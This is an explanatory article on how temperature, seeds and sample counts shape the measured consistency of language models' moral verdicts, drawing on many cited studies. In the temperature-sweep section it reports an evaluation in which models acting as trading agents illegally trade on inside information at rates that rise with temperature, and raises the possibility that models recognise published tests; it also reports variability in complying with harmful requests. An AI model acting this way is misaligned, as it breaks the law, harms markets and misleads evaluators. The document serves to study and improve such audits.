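# Decoding settings and reproducibility standards for moral consistency audits of language models

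## What a moral consistency audit measures and what reproducing it means

A moral consistency audit tests whether a language model gives the same ethical verdict when a question is repeated or reworded. The auditor collects ethical cases, sends each one to the model many times, sorts every answer into a verdict such as "permissible" or "narrator at fault", and counts how often the verdicts agree. People now take personal and moral problems to language models, and advice that changes with the wording of the question is hard to rely on, whatever its content. But the count also depends on factors unrelated to ethics: how much randomness the software allows, how many times the auditor asks, how much the model writes before it answers, and which version of the model is running. Two auditors who choose differently can get different consistency figures from the same model and the same cases.

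### One dilemma, asked many times

Suppose an auditor asks a model what to tell a friend who has spent three years on a bad novel and wants an opinion. Option A is to tell a white lie and praise the novel, and option B is to say it is bad. The auditor sends this dilemma 100 times, each time in a fresh conversation, and 62 answers choose praise. The auditor then reverses the order of the options and sends the dilemma another 100 times, and only 31 answers choose praise. Each batch estimates a verdict distribution, which is the probability of each verdict when one model receives one prompt under fixed settings.

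Those figures are invented, but the procedure is close to that of MoralChoice. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues gave this survey to 28 models in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023). Every scenario offers two actions. In 680 scenarios neither action is clearly better, as with telling a white lie, and in 687 one clearly is, such as stopping for a pedestrian. The researchers asked about each scenario in six forms, combining three question templates with two orderings of the options. They sampled several answers to each form and used a fixed rule to map the text onto one of the two actions, so that "A" and "I would praise the book" count as the same verdict. Averaging over the six forms gives the model's lean on the dilemma rather than on one phrasing of it. The analyst decides how to weight the phrasings, and Scherrer and colleagues warn that a different weighting can change the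 result.

### Where a changed verdict comes from

A model can give a different verdict when asked the same question again, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. The rate at which verdicts differ when a prompt is repeated unchanged is the noise floor. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured it in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* by giving four models 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each model judged each post three times. Depending on the model, the three verdicts failed to match in 4% to 13% of cases.

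Rewording a case can also change the verdict. The flip rate is the share of cases whose verdict changes after a stated change. In the same study, small edits, such as cutting a sentence or altering the weather, produced a flip rate of 7.5%, and retelling the story from another point of view produced 24.3%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the small edits do little beyond resampling. But their noise floor is higher than the flip rate chance alone would produce, because it counts a case as unstable if any of three runs differs, whereas a flip compares one reworded answer with the majority of those runs. If a model strays from its usual verdict one time in twenty, three runs will disagree in about 14% of cases, but a fresh answer will differ from the majority in under 6%. Even against this high floor, small edits had a measurable effect on GPT-4.1, with a flip rate of 7.3% compared with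 a floor of 3.9%.

People can also disagree about which rewordings leave the moral question unchanged. One narrator in the Reddit set had questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Most of the models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three of the four models switched to blaming him. The events are the same in both versions, but a reader might reasonably infer something about the man from the new last line. The researchers separate edits like this from those that should make no difference.

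Estimates of the size of the rewording effect differ widely. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reports mean flip rates below 9% for three frontier models given paraphrased clinical dilemmas, statistically indistinguishable from a 3% retest rate. Reversing the ethical content raised the rate sharply, as it should. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five model families each kept their verdict on at least nine of ten paraphrase pairs, though ten pairs is a very small test. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, found much larger effects when they placed nine models in simulated jobs, such as a monitoring agent that must decide whether to stop a chemical leak before legal review is finished. They drew 100 answers to each of five paraphrases at each of five levels of stakes. For one model, the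 rate of taking the action moved by 99 percentage points between paraphrases, and eight of the nine moved by more than 50 points in at least one scenario. The results differ partly because the clinical figure averages over many cases, which can hide large shifts in a few of them, while Libert and colleagues report the level of stakes with the largest shift in three scenarios that they built to have two defensible answers.

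Finally, the system that answers may have changed. Providers often sell access under a name that they can switch to a new version without notice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one such name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Even an unchanged model can return slightly different probabilities from one request to the next because of numerical differences in the machines that serve it. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, which draws on 1.35 million answers on 20 dilemmas, Huang (2026) therefore treats the model version, the form of the request and the date as part of the measured system.

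In the white-lie example, the auditor can attribute the fall from 62 to 31 to option order only if they ran both batches on the same model at about the same time, and if repeating the original order gives a result near 62 again.

### How scores become a verdict

A model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain in a tutorial on the subject:

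p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ exp(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over all candidate tokens, and T is the temperature, which the user can often set. The software draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

If a model is choosing between only two tokens, "A" with a score of 1.0 and "B" with a score of 0.5, then at a temperature of 1 the exponentials of the scores are 2.72 and 1.65, so "A" has probability 2.72/4.37, or 0.62. Dividing the scores by a lower temperature widens the gap between them.

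| Temperature | Probability of "A" (score 1.0) | Probability of "B" (score 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The scores are the same in every row. An auditor using a temperature of 0.1 would see "A" in about 99 answers out of 100 and might report a firm moral commitment, while one using a temperature of 1 would see only a slight preference for it. A temperature of exactly zero would make the formula divide by zero, so software usually handles that setting by always choosing the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

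The two-token case is a simplification because many models write several sentences before giving a verdict, and temperature affects every token. An early word can change the rest of the argument, so the final split between verdicts may not match the table.

Temperature is one of several decoding settings. With top-p, the software keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches p, rescales their probabilities and draws from that set. In the example above, with p at 0.6 and a temperature of 1, "A" alone would pass the threshold, so "B" could never appear. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens instead. The seed is the starting value of the random number generator, and reusing it repeats the same draws if the probabilities are also the same.

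The audit's design also includes a sample count and a reasoning budget. The sample count is how many independent answers the auditor draws for one prompt under one set of settings. The reasoning budget is how much text the model may produce before its verdict, set as a token limit or an effort level.

### Three meanings of "reproducible"

Scientists have never agreed on a single meaning of "reproducibility". In the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), reproducibility means getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, and replicability means getting them across studies that each collect their own data. Some fields swap the two terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results* adds that calling a study replicable can mean either that someone could repeat it or that repeating it would give the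 same result. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) uses the Association for Computing Machinery's definitions, which require either the same measuring system or an independently built one. It finds that a rerun on a commercial language model may meet neither requirement, because the model can change between the two studies and the original materials are often incomplete.

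For an audit it is clearer to say what has to come out the same.

An audit might count as reproduced only if a rerun returns the same answers word for word. This is a useful check on the software, but it is stricter than an ethical question requires, because two differently worded answers can give the same verdict.

Reproducing an audit might mean getting the same verdict distribution, within a stated error. If 62 of 100 answers give a particular verdict, the margin is roughly ten points either way, so a rerun with 57 reproduces the result but one with 31 does not. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, argue for this standard across the social sciences because a single run of a language model is only one draw from a range of possible results.

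Reproducing an audit might also mean that another team repeats it, perhaps with its own code and phrasing, and reaches the same conclusion, for instance that the model's answers put kindness above candour.

An audit can pass one of these tests and fail another, as Takemoto's study of how models judge driverless car accidents did. In each scenario, a car's brakes have failed, and the model must say whether "Case 1" or "Case 2" is the better outcome. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) reran the study on the same small open model, Llama 2 7B, with the same temperature, scenario-generation seed and 50,000 cases, and got virtually identical results. They then changed only the option labels, to "(A)" and "(B)". The model now almost always picked "(B)" or gave no usable answer, and its apparent moral preferences almost entirely reversed. This was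 partly because the outcome that spared more people had appeared under "Case 1" about three times as often as the outcome that spared fewer, so a habit of choosing "Case 1" looked like a preference for saving more people. The rerun reproduced the original distribution of results very closely, along with this design flaw, but the conclusion about the model's values did not hold when the labels changed.

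Greedy decoding can also make a model appear more morally consistent than it is. Under tightly controlled conditions, the white-lie audit would return identical text all 100 times, and every rerun would match it exactly. This wouldn't show that the model's moral judgment is stable, because another team sampling at a temperature of 1 could get different verdicts.

Conclusions can also be more reproducible than the outputs they are based on. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, asked eight models to extract the structure of written prompts, a task with no ethical content, and ranked them by how well repeated runs agreed. Most combinations of model and prompt never gave a perfect match across runs. Even so, when Sarkar redrew the set of prompts thousands of times, the model in last place stayed there in 99% of the redraws. The four in the middle kept their places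 in only 27% to 48%. The finding that the last-place model was the least stable would probably hold up elsewhere, but the rest of the ranking was mostly noise. No other team can now repeat the study as specified, because four of the eight models went out of service within ten weeks.

### Variation without an answer key

If a model multiplies 17 by 24 ten times and gets 408 in seven of them, the other three answers are errors that can be measured against the right answer. Moral dilemmas often have no right answer to compare with. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva note that correctness is undefined in this kind of judgement, so an auditor cannot dismiss changing verdicts as random variation around a true value. The closest substitute for a right answer is agreement among people. The ambiguous half of MoralChoice has no such reference, but for each scenario in the clear-cut half, a majority of three annotators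 had to find one action plainly preferable.

A verdict distribution near 50–50 is therefore hard to interpret, since it may reflect a hard case. Most models in the MoralChoice survey clearly favored one answer in the clear-cut scenarios and gave mixed answers in the ambiguous ones, which is roughly what one would hope for. In the Reddit data, verdicts that blamed everyone or no one changed 2.7 times as often under rewording as verdicts that blamed one side. Libert and colleagues, however, mark models down for rates near one half because people in identical situations then get opposite treatment. This criticism is fair for an agent that acts on its verdicts, but much less so for a model asked its view on a disputed question, where a steady 99% could just as easily be false confidence.

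An even split can also come from the order of the options rather than the difficulty of the scenario. If the white lie comes out at 50–50 after the auditor averages over both option orders, the model may have split evenly under each order, or it may have picked the second option every time. Oh and Demberg found the latter pattern in a version of the open model OLMo, which chose "Case 2" in 99% of 50,000 balanced scenarios and so appeared to have almost no preference on many of the moral dimensions they tested. Auditors can distinguish the two patterns by looking at each wording separately before averaging. Scherrer and colleagues do this with one measure for uncertainty within a wording and another for consistency across wordings. They found that some models gave mixed answers on clear-cut scenarios because their answers depended on the phrasing, while others gave mixed answers whatever the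 phrasing.

High consistency does not make a verdict good. In one simulated job, a customer asks a financial firm's agent how the firm uses personal data, and the agent has instructions to send people to the online policy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the details nearly every time, while Kimi K2.6 followed the instruction in 85% to 90% of runs. The two earned almost the same competence score, 0.81 and 0.80, although they did opposite things. The National Academies illustrate the general point with arrows on a target. A tight cluster shows precision, but a tighter one is no evidence of better aim when nobody knows where the bull's-eye is.

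In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, by having it write moral arguments and reward the ones it judged best. On ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios, reversing the options changed its verdict 14.3% of the time before training and 6.6% after, so by the usual measure it became far more consistent. But its accuracy on a set of fables with known morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted a user's slanted framing more often. When the researchers gave it each side of a quarrel in turn, it sided with whoever was telling the story in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training. Siding with both parties is also inconsistent, but an audit that only reorders the options would not detect it.

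## Choosing the temperature

Turning down the temperature is the easiest way to make a model look morally consistent. In the earlier example, a model chooses between "A" and "B", and "A" scores 0.5 higher. If p is the probability of "A", two independent answers agree, as both "A" or both "B", with probability p² + (1 − p)².

| Temperature | Probability of "A" | Two answers agree | Ten answers all agree |
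|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 53% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 61% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 99% | 94% |

The model is the same throughout, so an auditor who reports 99% agreement and leaves out the temperature has mostly reported the temperature.

Near ties still produce inconsistent answers at a low temperature. If the two scores were only 0.1 apart, "A" would have a probability of 0.73 at a temperature of 0.1, and two answers would agree just 61% of the time. An audit at 0.1 therefore mostly counts cases where the two scores are almost equal, while an audit at 1 also picks up mild preferences.

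Changing the temperature can reverse a ranking of models by consistency. Suppose model A gives two possible answers equal scores on a tenth of the cases and has a score gap of 10 on the rest, while model B has a gap of 1 on every case. At a temperature of 1, two sampled answers from model A differ 5% of the time on average, compared with 39% for model B. At 0.1, model A's answers still differ 5% of the time, but model B's almost never do. Any comparison of their consistency therefore needs to state the temperature.

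### The case for zero

Advocates of temperature zero claim that it removes sampling noise, treats every model alike, and shows the model's real answer.

Setting the temperature to zero largely removes noise from individual answers. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) gave twenty models about 225 short scenarios on cultural values, each with two legitimate courses of action, and repeated every scenario 30 or 50 times at temperature zero. The median model gave the same answer about 99.5% of the time, and six models never varied. The researchers calculate that the 6,000 to 11,000 answers from each model carried about as much information as 227 independent ones, so one answer per scenario would have done nearly as well. Some variation remains because servers can return different answers to identical requests even at temperature zero, and the least consistent model gave the same answer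 only 91.7% of the time.

Steadier answers don't necessarily make the audit's overall score more precise, however. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the main statistical argument against lowering the temperature to cut noise, and it applies directly to ethics. Suppose an auditor uses a sample of dilemmas to estimate how often a model favours honesty across a broad class of them. The estimate can be off because of which dilemmas were sampled and because of randomness in the model's answer to each one. If the model's probability of choosing honesty at a temperature of 1 is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across dilemmas, and the auditor collects one answer per dilemma, the choice of dilemmas contributes a variance of 1/12 and the randomness in the answers contributes 1/6, for a total of 1/4.

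A temperature of zero removes the random variation between repeated answers to a dilemma. But it also rounds every probability above one half up to 1 and every probability below it down to 0. This makes the dilemmas differ much more from one another, so the variance from choosing them rises from 1/12 to 1/4. With one answer per dilemma, the total variance is the same at temperatures of zero and 1, and 100 dilemmas give a standard error of 5 percentage points at either setting. Asking again at zero returns the same verdicts, but at 1 it reduces the error. Six answers per dilemma bring it down to 3.3 points, and unlimited answers would bring it to 2.9.

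Rounding can also shift the score. In Miller's second example, the probabilities are spread evenly from one third to 1, so the true average is 67%, but the score at temperature zero is 75%. He advises leaving the temperature alone unless the aim is to study the model at the new setting.

Miller's argument about variance assumes that the dilemmas are a sample from a larger population. If an auditor cares only about these hundred dilemmas, perhaps because a regulator chose them, there is no sampling error from the choice of dilemmas. Temperature zero then gives a nearly exact record of the model's greedy verdicts and takes little compute. It still rounds each verdict's probability to 0 or 1, which matters if anyone reads the record as a set of rates.

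### Whether one setting treats models alike

A temperature of zero is useful for comparing models because it means the same operation in all of them: always take the top token, however the scores are spaced. The effect of any other temperature depends on that spacing. Doubling all of a model's scores has exactly the same effect as halving its temperature, so a model that spaces its scores widely can behave at a temperature of 1 like another model at 0.5.

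Still, the ranking at temperature zero may not hold at other temperatures. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models and sorted the replies into refusal, partial help and compliance. Each model answered every request with five different seeds at each of four temperatures. This has the same form as a noise floor measurement, although the requests are not moral dilemmas. The table gives the percentage of requests for which the five replies were not all in the same category.

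| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

Gemma is the most stable of the four models at every temperature tested. Llama is nearly as stable at temperature 0 but the least stable at 1, while Qwen 3 is the least stable at 0 and the second most stable at 1. Some of the variation at 0 comes from the language model that sorted the replies rather than the models under test. Larsen attributes at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 unstable requests at 0 to the sorting alone.

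Several studies have found that temperature has little effect on the rankings or scores they measured. Didenko and colleagues reran eleven of their models at the temperatures the vendors recommend, and the new ranking by cultural values agreed strongly with the original, more than chance would explain. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) measured which countries Llama 3.3 70B prefers when it compares them on various traits. At five temperatures from 0 to 0.8, the rankings correlated at 0.976 or better with those at 1, and the average country moved by at most about half a place out of fifteen. *EMNLP* (2025) profiled fourteen models in the role of a teacher and found that temperature had little effect on personality scores or on the level of moral reasoning.

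But these studies measure which way a model leans, averaged over many items, whereas Larsen asks whether repeated answers match. In the two-token example, lowering the temperature raises agreement from 53% to 99% without changing which answer is more likely. An average can stay the same while the individual answers change, as it does in arithmetic. Grover (2025), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, found that the model Mixtral got 30.4% of its sums right with greedy decoding and 30.3% at a temperature of 1. So an auditor can often compare leanings measured at different temperatures, but comparing consistency scores that way is much riskier.

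Some providers don't accept a temperature of zero. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* ran Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen at zero but had to leave the Anthropic and OpenAI models at their defaults. Any difference in repeat stability between the two groups could come from the models or from the settings.

### Whether zero shows the model's real answer

When the verdict is a single token, greedy decoding returns the most likely verdict, which one could reasonably call the model's answer. But it gives the same result whether the probabilities of the two verdicts are split 62–38 or 99–1.

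If the model writes anything before its verdict, greedy decoding may not return the most likely verdict. Suppose a model opens its reply to the white-lie dilemma with "Honesty" 40% of the time and then always recommends telling the truth. It opens with "Friendship" or "Kindness" 30% of the time each and then always recommends praise. Sampled at a temperature of 1, the model recommends praise in 60% of its answers. Under greedy decoding, it always opens with "Honesty", the most likely first word, and so always recommends telling the truth.

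Something similar happens on tasks with right answers. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, tested four open models on coding, mathematics and questions about what characters in a story believe. For each question they typically drew 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Accuracy on nearly every question followed one of two curves. In one, the model is always right at temperature zero and gets worse as the temperature rises. In the other, it is always wrong at zero, improves to a peak at a higher temperature, and then declines. Many questions on the second curve were easy ones that the model usually got right with a little randomness, so its greedy answer was a poor guide to its ability. Nobody has drawn such curves for a large set of moral dilemmas, but the mechanism doesn't depend on a question having a right answer.

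A temperature of 1 is better suited to showing the model's own verdict distribution because it leaves the probabilities as the model computed them. Huang checked this on two open models by comparing how often each verdict appeared in sampled answers with the probability the model assigned to that verdict's token. The two matched best at an effective temperature of 1.00 for Nemotron and 0.90 for Qwen. This makes 1 a natural reference point for measuring a model's uncertainty, though people who use the model at another temperature will get a different mix of verdicts.

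### Stopping just short of zero

Some auditors go close to zero without reaching it. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, recommend 0.1. They had 15 models play 100 characters and answer, in character, the 30 items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a psychology survey that asks people to rate moral considerations and statements from 0 to 5. Each model answered every item ten times per character. The researchers took the standard deviation of each set of ratings, averaged these into a single figure σ̄, and defined moral robustness as its inverse:

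R = 1/σ̄

A model that always repeats its rating has a σ̄ of zero and infinite robustness. Every model approaches that limit as its temperature approaches zero, whatever moral ratings it gives.

Costa and colleagues calculated the whole temperature curve for five OpenAI models without sampling at every setting. They prompted each model to begin its answer with its rating, so the probabilities of the tokens "0" to "5" gave the distribution of ratings. They then put other values of T into the softmax formula to get the distribution at each temperature. As a check, they drew 50 answers per item from the smallest models at temperatures of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, and the results were close to the calculated curves. OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens, which sometimes left out a digit, but two ways of filling in the missing probability gave values of R within 0.004 of each other.

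Robustness fell quickly as the temperature rose. The gaps between models were widest at low temperatures, and the models' ranking was the same at every temperature tested. Costa and colleagues take this as support for reporting results at 0.1.

The method is excellent where it applies because it replaces dozens of requests per item with one. The recommendation has weaker support. The curves run from 0.3 to 1.3, so 0.1 lies outside the range in which the researchers showed that models keep their ranking. All five models come from one company. The method also covers only ratings given before any reasoning, and Larsen's models, which wrote full replies, did change rank.

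The formula also explains the widening gaps between models. Suppose two models each choose between two answers, whose scores differ by 0.5 in the first model and by 1 in the second. At a temperature of 1, their standard deviations are 0.48 and 0.44, so the second model is 1.1 times as robust. At 0.1, the standard deviations are 0.081 and 0.0067, so it is 12 times as robust. In the main results at 0.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 108 and the weakest models about 3.3. The ranking may well be right, but much of the 33-fold difference comes from the choice of temperature.

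### Why perfect agreement can be uninformative

In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025) reject a temperature of zero because of the repeatability that makes it attractive. They asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o to label texts for distorted patterns of thought, such as assuming the worst, and used agreement across five runs as a sign that a label was reliable. They argue that a label might recur at zero because the text strongly suggests it, or only because decoding allows a single option, and that there is no way to tell which from the results. This seems right for exactly zero, but the argument is weaker at 0.1, where near ties still produce some disagreement.

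Low variation can also inflate effect sizes, because an effect size divides the difference between two groups by the spread of answers. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, used four models to simulate the participants in 14 behavioural experiments that other researchers had already repeated with people. Twelve simulated effects at temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5 were larger than 4.0, and the largest was 21.6. No effect in the human studies exceeded 2.0. In three cases, changing the temperature reversed the direction of a significant effect, and the reversed effect was also significant.

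A moral consistency audit can inflate the effect of rewording if it divides the change in average rating by the standard deviation of the ratings. Suppose a new phrasing moves a model's average rating of an act from 3.0 to 3.2. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the effect size is 0.4, which most researchers would call modest. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the effect size is 4. Reporting the change in the original units, as 0.2 of a rating point, avoids this inflation.

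High temperatures can also reduce the number of usable answers. Saynova and colleagues discarded an experiment when a model failed to give a usable answer in 20% of cases. They kept 13 of Mistral 7B's 14 experiments at a temperature of 0.1 but only 5 at 1.5. An auditor who drops unusable answers at a high temperature may measure consistency only on the easier cases.

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) make the broadest case against greedy evaluation in *Stochastic CHAOS*. They argue that a language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and that an evaluator who keeps one output per prompt discards that information. They report four ways in which this misleads. Models that look perfectly reliable on a standard prompt often fail when it is reworded. Abilities that appear in larger models under repeated sampling can seem to be missing under greedy decoding. Methods that compare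 several lines of reasoning lose accuracy because greedy decoding makes every line the same. Greedy decoding also misses rare dangerous answers. For example, if a hypothetical model gives dangerous advice in 2% of its sampled answers, its greedy answer will probably be safe, but 100 sampled answers have an 87% chance of including at least one dangerous one.

The evidence from Joshi and colleagues supports drawing many answers per prompt, but they go too far in presenting it as a case against deterministic software. An auditor can sample at a temperature of 1 with a recorded list of seeds, on software that repeats its arithmetic exactly, and get varied answers that another team can regenerate word for word. They also concede that exact repeatability is valuable for debugging and for some scientific audits.

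### Provider defaults and middle values

An auditor who leaves the temperature unset measures what a developer who does the same will get. This fits Miller's advice and suits a buyer choosing between two services, since the buyer gets each model with its default temperature. It is less useful for explaining why the services differ, because a gap in consistency could come from the models or from their defaults. If a company builds an advice service on a model and sets a different temperature, an audit at the provider's default doesn't measure that service as it actually runs.

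Middle values, typically between 0.5 and 0.7, are a compromise that leaves enough randomness to reveal uncertainty without producing much nonsense. But the same value has different effects on different models. Sharma and colleagues began with GPT-4 at 0.7 because it was the default. When they switched to GPT-4o at the same setting, the labels varied noticeably more, and they settled by trial and error on testing both 0.5 and 0.7. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. With one of their prompts, moving from 0.5 to 0.7 lowered kappa from 0.78 to 0.73 for GPT-4 and from 0.63 to 0.52 for GPT-4o, widening the measured gap between the models from 0.15 to 0.21.

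Libert and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 for their simulated jobs because they wanted to mimic realistic deployment and to have most of their models vary enough to measure. The second reason is sound for a study of instability, but they offer no data on the temperatures that deployed agents use to support the first. They did, however, test how much temperature can matter.

### What a sweep reveals

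Libert and colleagues used an existing scenario in which a model acting as a trading agent can trade illegally on inside information. They ran seven models at every temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with 300 trials per model at each setting, for a total of 23,100 trials. They kept top-p at 1.0 so that it would not cut off unlikely tokens.

DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5.3% of trials at zero and in 53.3% at 0.6, after which the rate fell again. Qwen3 235B rose from 1.7% at zero to about 30% at 0.7 and above, with more than half of the increase coming before 0.3. Mistral Small 3.2 offended in 59% to 76% of trials at every temperature, slightly less often at the higher ones. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B stayed at zero throughout. (The paper's text does not describe the result for the seventh model, Llama 3.3 70B.)

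An auditor who tested DeepSeek only at temperature zero would have thought it nearly law-abiding. The 48-point rise is about fifteen times its standard error, so chance can't account for it. The two-token formula can't explain the rise and later fall, because under it a higher temperature always moves the probability of an unlikely answer closer to 50%. DeepSeek's results look more like the curves that Orly and colleagues found, in which a little randomness produces text that greedy decoding never reaches. Libert and colleagues don't explain the later decline, but it may be that text generated at high temperatures less often ends in a properly formed trade.

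Mistral's result is odd in a different way. Greedy decoding of one fixed prompt should produce a rate of either 0% or 100%, yet Mistral's rate was somewhere between 59% and 76% at temperature zero. Its answers evidently varied for some reason other than temperature.

The three models that never traded on inside information might be firmly disposed against it, or they might recognise a published test. Libert and colleagues also ran 27,000 trials of reworded versions of the scenario on these models and found no violations, but they acknowledge that this doesn't settle the question because the rewordings kept the scenario's structure.

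They also report a noise floor of 3 to 10 percentage points, the amount by which results at a fixed temperature varied across six repeated runs of 300 trials. They found that lowering the temperature did not reduce it. If this means the gap between the highest and lowest run, sampling error explains most of it. The standard error of a rate p measured over N independent trials is √(p(1 − p)/N). For a rate of 30% and 300 trials, that is 2.6 points, and the highest and lowest of six such runs will typically be about 7 points apart. The expected gap is about 3 points at a rate of 5% and a little over 7 at 50%, where a gap of 10 would still be well within the normal range. The figures therefore don't show a source of instability beyond sampling error.

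The same formula explains why the variation didn't shrink with the temperature. The variation depends on the rate, and Mistral's rate hardly changed. The random variation at temperature zero still needs explaining, because sampling should have stopped there.

Libert and colleagues used a single wording in their temperature sweep and tested other wordings only at 0.7. Their data therefore don't establish their conclusion that the large effects of paraphrasing in their main study are not artefacts of running it at 0.7. Testing whether paraphrases matter as much at 0 or at 1 would require varying wording and temperature together.

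An auditor can shorten a full temperature sweep, which requires many requests. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* checked the main results of its country-preference study by adding five temperatures on one model. Where the verdict is the first token, the method of Costa and colleagues gives the whole curve from a single set of requests. Choosing the main temperature before seeing the results also matters, because an auditor could otherwise report almost any violation rate from 5% to 53% for DeepSeek.

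Pooling the temperatures into one score can overstate how inconsistent a model is for any one user. In Larsen's pooled results, Llama 3.1 8B gave more than one kind of reply to 27.3% of requests. This is higher than the figure at any single temperature because a request counts as unstable if any of its 20 replies differs, including replies at settings that no single user would combine. A pooled score also depends on which temperatures the auditor included.

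### Matching the temperature to the question

Rewording tests show most clearly why an auditor has to settle the audit question before choosing a temperature. In the white-lie example, reversing the options cut the share of answers recommending praise from 62% to 31%. For a one-token verdict, greedy decoding would turn that into a change from always recommending praise to never recommending it. It would do the same to a trivial shift from 51% to 49%, and it would miss a fall from 95% to 55%. An auditor who wants to know how much a rewording matters should compare the two wordings' verdict distributions at the same temperature above zero.

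| What the auditor wants to know | Suitable temperature | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a rerun returns the same text | 0 | Gives no measure of how close the verdict was |
| How strongly the model favours a verdict | 1, or token probabilities if the verdict comes first | May not match what users receive |
| How much a rewording shifts the verdict | 1, or the product's own setting, for both wordings | The size of the shift may differ at other settings |
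| How often users of a product will get conflicting verdicts | The product's own setting | Does not carry over to other products |
| Which of several models is most consistent | Several, including 1 and any in actual use | There may be no single ranking |
| Whether the model ever gives a rare harmful verdict | The product's own setting, then higher ones | Needs many answers per dilemma |

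## Seeds and why identical requests still give different answers

An auditor who samples at a temperature of 1 can record the seed so that another team can repeat the same random draws. The other team may still get different answers, because each verdict also depends on the model's output probabilities, which can change slightly from one request to the next.

### What a seed fixes

Hydari and Iqbal explain sampling as a lookup on a line from 0 to 1. The software gives each token a stretch of the line as long as its probability, generates a number between 0 and 1, and picks the token whose stretch contains that number. In the white-lie example, "A" (praise the novel) covers the line from 0 to 0.62 and "B" (say it is bad) covers the rest, so 0.61 produces "A". The numbers come from a formula that always produces the same series from the same seed.

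Suppose the server later gives "A" a probability of 0.60. The same seed yields 0.61 again, but that number now falls in the range for "B", so the verdict changes.

Reproducing an answer exactly requires the same weights, prompt, decoding code and arithmetic, as well as the same seed. If all of these match, the first token is the same, so the second token is chosen from the same context, and so on to the end of the answer.

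A repeated request must also receive the same random numbers each time, and on a busy server it may not. The usual sampling function in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, doesn't give repeatable draws when a server processes several requests together. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a replacement function for use in SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. The replacement computes random noise for each token from the seed, adds it to the token's score, and picks the token with the highest total. The noise follows a Gumbel distribution, so each token is picked with exactly its softmax probability.

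### One seed for many requests

If an auditor sends the white-lie dilemma 100 times with a seed of 42 each time, and the seed reproduces the output exactly, all 100 answers are the same. The auditor has one sample and 99 copies, and can't use their agreement to estimate how the model's verdicts are split. If the seed reproduces the output imperfectly, the answers vary a little, but this variation comes from the server's arithmetic and is of little use for estimating the split. To estimate a verdict distribution, the auditor needs to use a different seed for each request, such as 1 to 100, and log the seeds.

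Default seeds make it easy to mistake a repeated run for an independent replication. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, this open-source serving program uses a seed of 42 in its deterministic mode unless the request supplies another. vLLM, another open-source serving program, has a default seed of 0, and its results stay consistent from run to run even above temperature zero, according to vLLM's *Reproducibility*. An auditor who restarts vLLM and repeats the whole audit may therefore be repeating the same draws.

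Using one seed for every dilemma can also bias the overall score. Suppose the software resets the random number generator to that seed before each request, the verdict is the first token, and the first random number is 0.37. The model then answers "A" on every dilemma where "A" has a probability above 0.37. If those probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the audit reports "A" on 63% of dilemmas, although the average probability of "A" is 50%. Adding dilemmas doesn't reduce this error, because they all use the same random number.

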